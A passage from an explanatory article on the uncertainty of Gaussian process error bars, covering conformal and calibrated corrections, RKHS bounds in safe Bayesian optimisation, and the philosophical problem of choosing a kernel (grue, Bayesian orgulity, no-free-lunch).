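The corrections helped most where the ordinary intervals were worst. Papadopoulos's method widened the intervals by 59% for Goldstein–Price and narrowed them by 40% for Branin. The average widths for BCR-GP are harder to interpret because its intervals for Branin were on average 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary ones but contained fewer values. The method multiplies all the intervals from one data set by the same factor, so it must have narrowed them for some data sets and greatly widened them for others.

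In a separate test on a six-input Hartmann function, CPS-GP had the right coverage on average when Pion and Vazquez chose the hyperparameters using independent data. Choosing them from the same measurements used for prediction lowered the coverage, but the effect almost disappeared with about 20 measurements per input variable. Setting aside part of the data for the hyperparameters would restore the guarantee, but with 60 measurements, setting aside half more than tripled the typical prediction error, from 0.30 to 1.03.

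### A second Gaussian process for the error bars

Multiplying every error bar by the same factor does not change their relative widths. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, change these by using one set of hyperparameters for the predictions and another for the error bars.

One method fits an ordinary Gaussian process to part of the data and keeps its posterior mean. The upper end of a 95% interval is then a curve that lies above 97.5% of the values in a second part of the data, the calibration set. This curve is the posterior mean plus a multiplier times a new standard deviation, computed with new lengthscales. Many combinations of lengthscales and multiplier meet the 97.5% condition, so the method chooses the one whose curve stays closest to the posterior mean. It finds the lower end in the same way.

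On seven standard data sets, the resulting 95% intervals were between a third and just over half as wide as those from a method that only rescales the original standard deviation. The calibration error, averaged over 21 levels, was about the same. On the largest data set, however, the log score was worse (3.6, against −1.3 for simple rescaling; lower is better), probably because some values lay far outside the narrow intervals.

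Capone and colleagues state that with N calibration values, the share of new values below each curve is within 1/(N + 1) of the intended share. Their proof uses a theorem that assumes the curves were chosen without looking at the calibration set, but their procedure picks the lengthscales that look best on that set. Those lengthscales may fit the calibration values partly by chance, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them. The effect is probably small when there are many more calibration values than lengthscales.

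### Chosen inputs and places without data

Measurements are exchangeable if the analyst draws all the inputs, including the new one, at random from the same distribution. They generally are not if the analyst places the inputs on a grid, if an optimisation program picks each input based on earlier results, or if the analyst chooses the new input for a particular reason.

Even with random inputs, the 95% coverage is an average over inputs. If a function has a narrow spike that covers 3% of the inputs, the intervals could miss the whole spike and still have 97% coverage. The 95% is also an average over data sets. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set, coverage with 99 calibration values falls below 90% for about one data set in 40.

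Conformal correction can fail badly when extrapolating. Suppose the kernel is fixed and the engineer with the pipe has noise-free readings from before the valve opens, all equal to the prior mean, and wants an interval for the flow afterwards. Any guess other than the prior mean gets the largest score, because the readings agree perfectly with each other. With 18 readings, the 95% conformal interval is infinite. With 19, it shrinks to a single value, the flow from before the valve opened. That is even narrower than the ordinary error bar, which was already too small.

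Engineers who rely on error bars in such places add knowledge from outside the data. For example, the Wide Area Augmentation System, which sends corrections to aircraft using GPS over the United States, uses a Gaussian process to estimate how much the upper atmosphere delays satellite signals. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (Ovadia, 2026) describes how the system enlarges the error bars by multiplying the variance by a factor that grows with the misfit between the model and the data. The factor is large even when the fit is good, because a disturbed atmosphere can look calm by chance. With 30 degrees of freedom and a misfit equal to its expected value, the formula multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7. A separate "threat model" covers disturbances that could occur where there are few measurements.

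### Bounds for every function in a class

The bound described earlier for noise-free data, |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√v(x), holds for every function whose norm in the kernel's RKHS is at most B. A similar bound exists for noisy data:

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta_n\sqrt{v(x)}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all inputs and all sample sizes at once. The function is fixed, and the probability is over the noise alone. If its assumptions are right, the bound therefore applies to any chosen input, even one far from the data.

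Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, trace this form to a 2010 paper by Srinivas and others. They say that the version analysts now use most comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017):

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{n-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

Here R limits the size of the noise, and $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the most information that any n − 1 measurements could give about the function. This quantity is hard to calculate, and the bounds tend to be very wide.

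Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a number that a computer can calculate from the actual inputs. If the noise is normal with the variance σ² that the model assumes, and σ² is at most 1, the multiplier becomes

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+K/\sigma^2\right)+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For example, suppose an analyst has two readings one lengthscale apart and uses a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.05. The square root is then 3.0. If B is 1, the error bars extend 4 standard deviations to either side instead of 1.96, and if B is 10, they extend 13. In simulations by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe with 50 readings, β was between 4.2 and 5.0, and the true function stayed inside the band in every repetition.

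### The norm depends on the kernel

The bound requires a value for B, which the analyst cannot get from the measurements, as the earlier noise-free example showed.

The norm also depends on the kernel. Take the bell-shaped curve exp(−x²/2). Under a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale ℓ, its squared norm is

$$\frac{1}{\ell\sqrt{2-\ell^2}}$$

| Lengthscale of the model's kernel | Norm of the same curve |
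|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.42 or more | infinite |

With a lengthscale of 1.5, no B is valid for this curve, because the curve is not in that kernel's RKHS.

When the lengthscale of a squared exponential kernel is too short, the bound still holds with one input if the analyst multiplies B by the square root of the ratio of the longer lengthscale to the shorter. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argue that the bound holds without this change, which is not quite right. In the table, the norm of the curve nearly doubles when the lengthscale drops from 1 to 0.2, and the correction factor is √5, or about 2.2. In Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's simulations, using a lengthscale of 0.2 instead of 0.5 caused no failures, so the bound was looser than it needed to be.

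Too long a lengthscale did cause failures. With a lengthscale of 0.5 instead of 0.2 and δ = 0.0001, the band failed too often for 13 of 50 functions. They therefore derived a wider bound that remains valid if the analyst knows the largest possible difference between the values of the right and the wrong kernel. It contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. With amplitude 1, a function with norm 2, like the one in their illustration, always stays between −2 and 2, so the limit on the norm alone would have given a much narrower range without any data.

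### Safety without the norm

The difficulty of choosing B affects SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning machines or medical treatments without trying dangerous settings. It tries a new setting only if the bounds show that the result will stay above a safety limit. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical β with a convenient number such as 2, 3 or 4, so the safety guarantee no longer holds.

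One experiment ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a random function from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel, using the correct kernel each time. β was calculated for a target failure rate of 1%.

| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem either, because the bounds may become so wide that no new setting looks safe and the search stops. Engineers also have no sense of what a large norm would be for their problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) likewise concludes that there is currently no way to derive B from what engineers typically know.

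Fiedler, Menn and colleagues' remedy is to take the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, LoSBO, requires a limit L on how steeply the function can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a measurement gave y, a setting at distance d is safe when

$$y - E - L\,d \ge h$$

where h is the safety limit. For example, if a reading is 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 and the safety limit is 3, every setting within 0.75 is safe. The Gaussian process only decides which of the safe settings to try next, so a bad kernel can waste experiments but cannot cause an accident. The limit on the slope is also an assumption, but an engineer may know how fast a temperature or a pressure can change.

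Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this but still assumes that the function lies in the RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. It also points out that a limit on the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Measurements alone set no upper limit on the norm, so any such guarantee needs a further assumption about which functions are likely.

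### Reporting several kernels at once

An analyst who cannot choose between kernels can calculate an interval with each of them and report the envelope, which runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. Unlike averaging over kernels, this doesn't require prior probabilities for them. The envelope contains the true value whenever any kernel's interval does, so its coverage at every input is at least as high as that of any kernel in the set.

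In the earlier example with two noise-free measurements of 1, at x = 0 and x = 1, the intervals at the midpoint are:

| Kernels | 95% interval or envelope |
|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.76 to 1.44 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.25 to 1.86 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | −0.45 to 2.22 |
| Envelope of the first two | 0.25 to 1.86 |
| Envelope of all three | −0.45 to 2.22 |

Here the envelope is the interval of the roughest kernel in the set, so the result depends on whether that kernel is included. This is common for predictions between measurements, because the kernels' intervals mostly have similar centres but different widths. An envelope adds more when the centres differ too, as in Li and colleagues' combined cosmological data, where two kernels give Hubble constants of 65.7 and 70.1.

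The set of kernels needs a limit, because if it includes every amplitude, the envelope is infinitely wide at every unmeasured input. One rule could be to use Stephenson and colleagues' test, which accepts kernels that are no further from the original than refitted kernels are. With their search over stationary kernels, the envelope would be modest in width, but the set would leave out the Matérn kernels if the original is a squared exponential. Another rule is to include every standard kernel that passes a check on held-out data. For Graziani and Ngom's data, this would exclude the squared exponential and keep the two Matérn kernels. With few data, hardly any kernel fails the check, so the width depends on which kernels the analyst listed.

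### Imprecise Gaussian processes

In imprecise probability, statisticians represent ignorance with a set of priors and report the lowest and highest answers the set gives. The set should be so wide that it implies almost nothing before the data arrive, but it must still allow learning, a condition called prior near-ignorance. Mangili's *A prior near-ignorance Gaussian Process model for nonparametric regression* applies this idea to Gaussian processes, for which analysts usually just set the prior mean to zero.

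A set of priors can easily be too wide. Suppose the function is an unknown constant plus a Gaussian process with mean zero. The prior for the constant is normal with mean m and variance 1, and the set contains one such prior for every m. Whatever the data, the posterior mean of the constant can take any value, depending on m, so the analyst never learns anything about the constant. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves a comparable result for predictions of categorical outcomes. If the set allows any probability for some outcome before the data are seen, it still does afterward.

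Learning becomes possible if priors with extreme means are also vaguer. Let the variance of the constant be (1 + |m|)/c instead of 1, where c is a positive number. The set still allows any prior mean. But if the weighted average of the measurements lies between −1 and 1, the posterior mean of the constant can now vary by at most

$$\pm\frac{c}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a list of n ones. The analyst has to choose c, and doubling it doubles the range. Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, construct sets that balance ignorance and learning in this way for a family of simpler models. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) does so for a prior over unknown probability distributions. That model also has a parameter that the analyst must choose, which is why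 its ignorance is only "near".

In the Dirichlet model, the effect of the initial ignorance vanishes as data accumulate, but in a Gaussian process, whether it vanishes depends on where the measurements are. With c = 1, a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, and noise-free measurements at x = 0 and x = 1, the range for the constant is ±0.68. Unlimited measurements between those two inputs would reduce it only to ±0.67. Midway between the two original measurements, the posterior mean of the function varies by ±0.08, but far from the data it varies by ±0.68.

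All members of this set have the same kernel, so the range reflects uncertainty about the function's general level but not about its smoothness or lengthscale.

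## Is the choice of kernel arbitrary?

Every correction in the previous section needed an assumption that the data could not supply, such as a limit on the slope or a list of kernels. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the priors. Bayesian epistemology holds that a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities and that the person should update them by conditioning on evidence. Conditioning doesn't determine which probabilities to start from, so two people can condition on the same data and still disagree. For a Gaussian process, the starting point consists mostly of the kernel, so the question is what makes one kernel a better starting point than another.

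### Grue

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims disagree about emeralds that are not examined before the date. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the riddle shows that even someone who knew that past patterns will continue would not know which pattern to continue, because the past always contains several.

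Kernels can be grue too. Take any kernel k and a threshold beyond the last measurement, and define

$$k_a(x,x') = s(x)\,s(x')\,k(x,x')$$

where s(x) is 1 up to the threshold and a constant a beyond it. This is a valid kernel, because its functions are draws from the original process multiplied by s(x). At the measured inputs, it is identical to k, so the two have the same marginal likelihood however many measurements the analyst takes before the threshold. Beyond it, the prediction and its standard deviation are a times and |a| times the original ones.

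For example, suppose k is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, the prior mean is zero, the last noise-free measurement is 1 at x = 0, and the threshold is at x = 0.5.

| Value of a | Prediction at x = 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary kernel) | 0.37 | −1.45 to 2.19 |
| 3 | 1.10 | −4.36 to 6.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.22 |
| −1 | −0.37 | −2.19 to 1.45 |

The objection that the other three kernels single out x = 0.5 for no reason depends on starting from the ordinary kernel. An analyst who starts from the kernel with a = 3 would describe the ordinary kernel as one whose functions suddenly shrink to a third at x = 0.5. Goodman made the same point about grue when he noted that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Preferring stationary kernels doesn't settle the matter, because a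 kernel that is stationary in one variable, such as redshift, is not stationary in its logarithm.

Goodman answered that some words, such as "green", are fit for prediction because people have long used them successfully to make predictions. By that standard the squared exponential would be one of the best kernels, since it is among the most widely used, but much of its popularity comes from software defaults.

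The riddle arises even with ordinary kernels. The two Matérn kernels compared earlier, which have the same ratio of amplitude to lengthscale, diverge beyond the data.

### The error bar as a report of belief

Subjective Bayesians accept any starting probabilities that obey the rules of probability, a requirement called coherence. Their best-known argument for coherence is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. On this view, the kernel is the analyst's opinion, and the error bar follows from that opinion and the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that an analyst whose prior really expresses their beliefs must also believe that the resulting predictions are the best available.

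This position is modest and hard to refute, but few analysts believe what their kernels imply. In the earlier example of ten noise-free measurements crowded at one input, the squared exponential's standard deviation one lengthscale away was 0.0003. An analyst who really held that opinion should gladly bet at odds of 100 million to one that the function's value there lies within 0.002 of the prediction. Most people would refuse, so the kernel overstates their confidence.

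The subjective Bayesian can reply that such an analyst should think harder and find a kernel that does match their beliefs. But beliefs about functions are usually vague, and as Stephenson and colleagues stress, infinitely many kernels fit them. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) go further in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, arguing that statisticians always choose priors over functions for mathematical convenience and no longer pretend that these represent anyone's beliefs.

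### Default priors

Objective Bayesians look for a prior that anyone without special knowledge should adopt. The oldest idea is to give every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a lengthscale ℓ is between 0.1 and 10. If all values of ℓ in that range are equally probable, ℓ exceeds 1 with probability 91%, but if all values of 1/ℓ are equally probable, that probability is 9%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned uniform probabilities as a neutral expression of ignorance.

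Standard "ignorant" priors can also fail to give a usable posterior. One example has noise-free readings that are not all equal, a prior mean of zero and the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. After averaging over the amplitude A with the hyperprior 1/A, the marginal likelihood depends only on the lengthscale ℓ. It approaches a positive constant as ℓ goes to zero, and falls only as 1/√ℓ as ℓ goes to infinity. The total posterior probability is therefore infinite with a flat hyperprior on ℓ, because of the long lengthscales, and also with the hyperprior 1/ℓ, because of the short ones. This happens however many readings there are.

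Statisticians have designed more careful default priors, which give everyone who uses them the same answer from the same data and can keep the worst-case error small over all the cases the model allows. But these priors generally concern the numbers inside a kernel family and take the family as given. Karvonen and Oates do suggest a default family, the Matérn kernels with ν = 3/2 or 5/2, but they call the search for a general recommendation largely futile. Their advice also assumes that the analyst has already settled on a stationary kernel, and they remark in a footnote that this choice is probably not reasonable.

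### The prior as a testable assumption

Gelman and Shalizi reject both positions. They regard the prior as part of the model, a compromise between scientific knowledge, mathematical convenience and computing time. It doesn't have to match anyone's belief or be uniquely correct. The analyst states the prior, works out its implications and checks them against the data.

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The computer simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one by some chosen statistic T. The analyst then looks at the probability

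$$\Pr\left(T(\mathbf{y}^{\text{rep}}) > T(\mathbf{y}) \mid \mathbf{y}\right)$$

where **y**ʳᵉᵖ is a simulated data set. For a kernel that may be too smooth, T could be the number of neighbouring readings that lie on the same side of the fitted curve. If the model mistakes a ripple for noise, the real data will have many more such pairs than nearly all the simulated data.

Gelman and Shalizi illustrate the approach with a study of American voters. They first assumed that income affects voting equally in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect vary by state, and found that rich and poor people's votes differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They found this by checking a model, without calculating the probability that any model was true.

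They consider checking essential because conditioning on data cannot reveal that every option in the prior is wrong. With more data, the posterior concentrates on the options closest to the truth, as measured by likelihood, but even these may be far from it in the ways that matter.

A check can only use existing data, though, and the four kernels in the table above would all pass or fail together. Statisticians also dispute how often posterior predictive checks detect a bad model, since the simulated data come from a model already fitted to the real data. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing a check means little unless a wrong model would probably have failed it.

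### More than one kernel

Some philosophers and statisticians think that using a single kernel overstates what the analyst knows. On their view, vague evidence doesn't justify precise probabilities, and a set of distributions represents the analyst's beliefs better than a single distribution. The imprecise Gaussian processes of the previous section apply this idea to the prior mean, and an envelope over several kernels applies it to the kernel.

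In the earlier example with two measurements of 1, the probability that the function exceeds 0.5 at the midpoint is 99.97% under the squared exponential kernel and 72% under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. An engineer with no reason to prefer either kernel could honestly report the whole range from 72% to 99.97%. Reporting only 99.97% would convey confidence that comes from the choice of kernel.

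Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, opposes this view, and his argument concerns pairs of bets. Suppose someone offers the engineer two:

- The engineer wins 15 if the function exceeds 0.5 and loses 60 if it doesn't.
- The engineer loses 10 if the function exceeds 0.5 and wins 65 if it doesn't.

Under the squared exponential, only the bet that wins 15 is worth taking, and under the Matérn kernel, only the bet that wins 65 is. If the engineer may refuse any bet that is a bad one under either kernel, the engineer may refuse both. But the two together pay 5 whatever happens, so refusing both gives up a certain gain. Defenders of imprecision can answer that the fault is in the rule for refusing bets, because the pair is worth taking under both kernels. This answer is harder to apply when the bets are offered one at a time.

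The set also needs a limit, as the envelope did. Gelman and Shalizi think that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be impossible to work with or interpret.

### Certain of success

The philosopher Gordon Belot argues that Bayesianism has a deeper fault. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), he imagines a person who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. After each digit, the person states a probability that the whole sequence is periodic. The person succeeds if this probability eventually settles on the correct side of one half.

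Deciding whether a sequence of digits is periodic is very hard, because every finite string of digits begins some periodic sequences and some that are not. Belot calls a prior open-minded if no finite string of digits would permanently settle the opinion of someone who holds it. An adversary can keep any such person from ever settling on an answer by showing a repeating pattern until their probability of periodicity rises above one half, then breaking the pattern until it falls below, and so on endlessly.

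Belot shows that these failures are typical in a precise sense. If two players take turns adding strings of digits to the sequence, and one of them wants the person to fail, that player can always make that happen, whatever the other does. Topologists therefore count the set of sequences on which the person succeeds as negligibly small. Yet a standard theorem implies that every Bayesian assigns probability zero to failing. Belot thinks a reasonable person may expect some chance of failure, and that Bayesianism is wrong to rule this out.

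Belot (2013) makes a similar argument about calibration in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. He considers a forecaster who gives a daily probability of snow. If it snows exactly on the days when this probability is below one half, the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but Belot proves that every forecaster is miscalibrated on topologically typical sequences.

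For any kernel, the 95% intervals have 95% coverage on average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process with that kernel. Fixing the smoothness of a Matérn kernel at ν = 5/2 also gives probability zero to the set of functions that ν = 3/2 would typically produce, since priors with different smoothness are orthogonal.

Philosophers have answered Belot in several ways:

- Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object to the topological standard, which they say would itself require extreme beliefs. For a fair coin, for example, the share of heads tends to one half with probability one, but the sequences with this property form a topologically negligible set. A rule against giving such sets probability one would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. Cisewski and colleagues propose that modesty should instead mean letting new facts settle disagreements.
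- Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that this misses Belot's best argument, which needs modesty only to be permissible. They defend a reply by Adam Elga that gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events in a list must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without this rule, a Bayesian may expect to fail with positive probability.
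- Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, shows that a set of priors can be open-minded and still give at least a 50% probability to its own failure. Each prior in the set is certain that it will settle on the right answer, but there may never be a time when all of them have. Weatherson admits that no rational person would hold the particular set in his proof, and that its modesty disappears once the digits start to repeat.

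None of these replies helps much with an ordinary Gaussian process, which has a single countably additive prior. But Belot's target is Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, and he sees no special problem for a statistician who uses it pragmatically. An analyst who treats the kernel as a working assumption can doubt it, even though the resulting probabilities don't account for that doubt, and can use Gelman and Shalizi's checks to test it.

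### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems in machine learning, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no starting point is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. The three mornings can turn out in eight ways. Any prediction rule makes no errors in one of these cases, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. If all eight cases are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

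Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and that anyone who prefers one must show that it suits the real world better. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that all histories are equally probable. It describes a world in which nothing can be learned, and they see no reason to adopt it. For a Gaussian process, the equivalent assumption is itself a strange choice of kernel, one that is zero for any two different inputs, so that no value carries information about any other. The prediction at a new input is then always the prior mean, and its error bar never shrinks.

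They do accept the weaker conclusion that every rule using only data fails in some situations where another rule succeeds. But they point out that many learning methods take both data and a model as inputs, and that such a method can be justified relative to the model. Gaussian process regression is an example. Whichever kernel the analyst supplies, the regression formula gives the weights with the smallest expected squared error if that kernel is right.

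Choosing between kernels by their performance on held-back data has a similar justification. For classification, Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider an analyst who trains m methods on half of n data points and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the other half. On average, its error rate on new cases is at most √(ln m / n) higher than that of the best of the m methods. With 100 methods and 1,000 data points, the difference is at most 7 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the data, and the best method may itself be poor.

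The model still needs a justification, which will rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems add nothing to the old problem of induction, the question of why past observations should tell us anything about new ones.

### Arbitrary and unjustified

In practice, the justification for a kernel comes from knowledge of the subject. Gelman and Shalizi cite the philosopher John Norton's example of the melting point of bismuth. A few samples are enough to establish it, because chemists already know that samples of a pure element have the same physical properties. They don't need a general principle that nature is uniform.

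Similar knowledge can support particular features of a kernel:

- **Periodicity.** Plants take up carbon dioxide in the growing season, which justifies a yearly cycle in a model of its concentration. It doesn't settle the formula for how quickly the shape of the cycle changes.
- **Smoothness.** The water level in a tank accumulates the inflow, so it has one more derivative than the inflow has. An engineer who knows that the inflow is continuous but jagged can rule out a kernel with ν = 1/2 for the level.
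- **Lengthscale.** Doctors know that a patient's heart rate can change within minutes, so a lengthscale of several days would be a mistake.

Occasionally, the kernel's whole formula follows from physics. If friction slows a small particle in a fluid in proportion to its speed, and molecules push it at random, its velocity has exactly the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. The lengthscale, in units of time, is the particle's mass divided by its friction coefficient, and the amplitude is proportional to the temperature divided by the mass. This model is still an idealisation, and it fails over times so short that individual collisions matter.

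Most kernel choices are partly arbitrary, but that doesn't make them unjustified. A choice is arbitrary if the reasons for it support other options equally well, and unjustified if the conclusion depends on a feature of the kernel that the analyst has no reason to assume. An analyst who knows only that a function is differentiable may choose a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or ν = 5/2, and if both lead to the same decision, the choice is harmless. But an analyst who uses the squared exponential by default and relies on its tiny error bars in a gap in the data needs a reason to think that the function is analytic.

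Knowledge of the subject can also resolve Goodman's riddle in a particular case. If an engineer is measuring the flow through a pipe and knows that a valve will open at x = 0.5 and triple it, the engineer should use the kernel with a = 3, whose functions triple beyond x = 0.5, rather than the ordinary one. Without knowledge of the valve, that kernel would look absurd, even if the measurements were the same.
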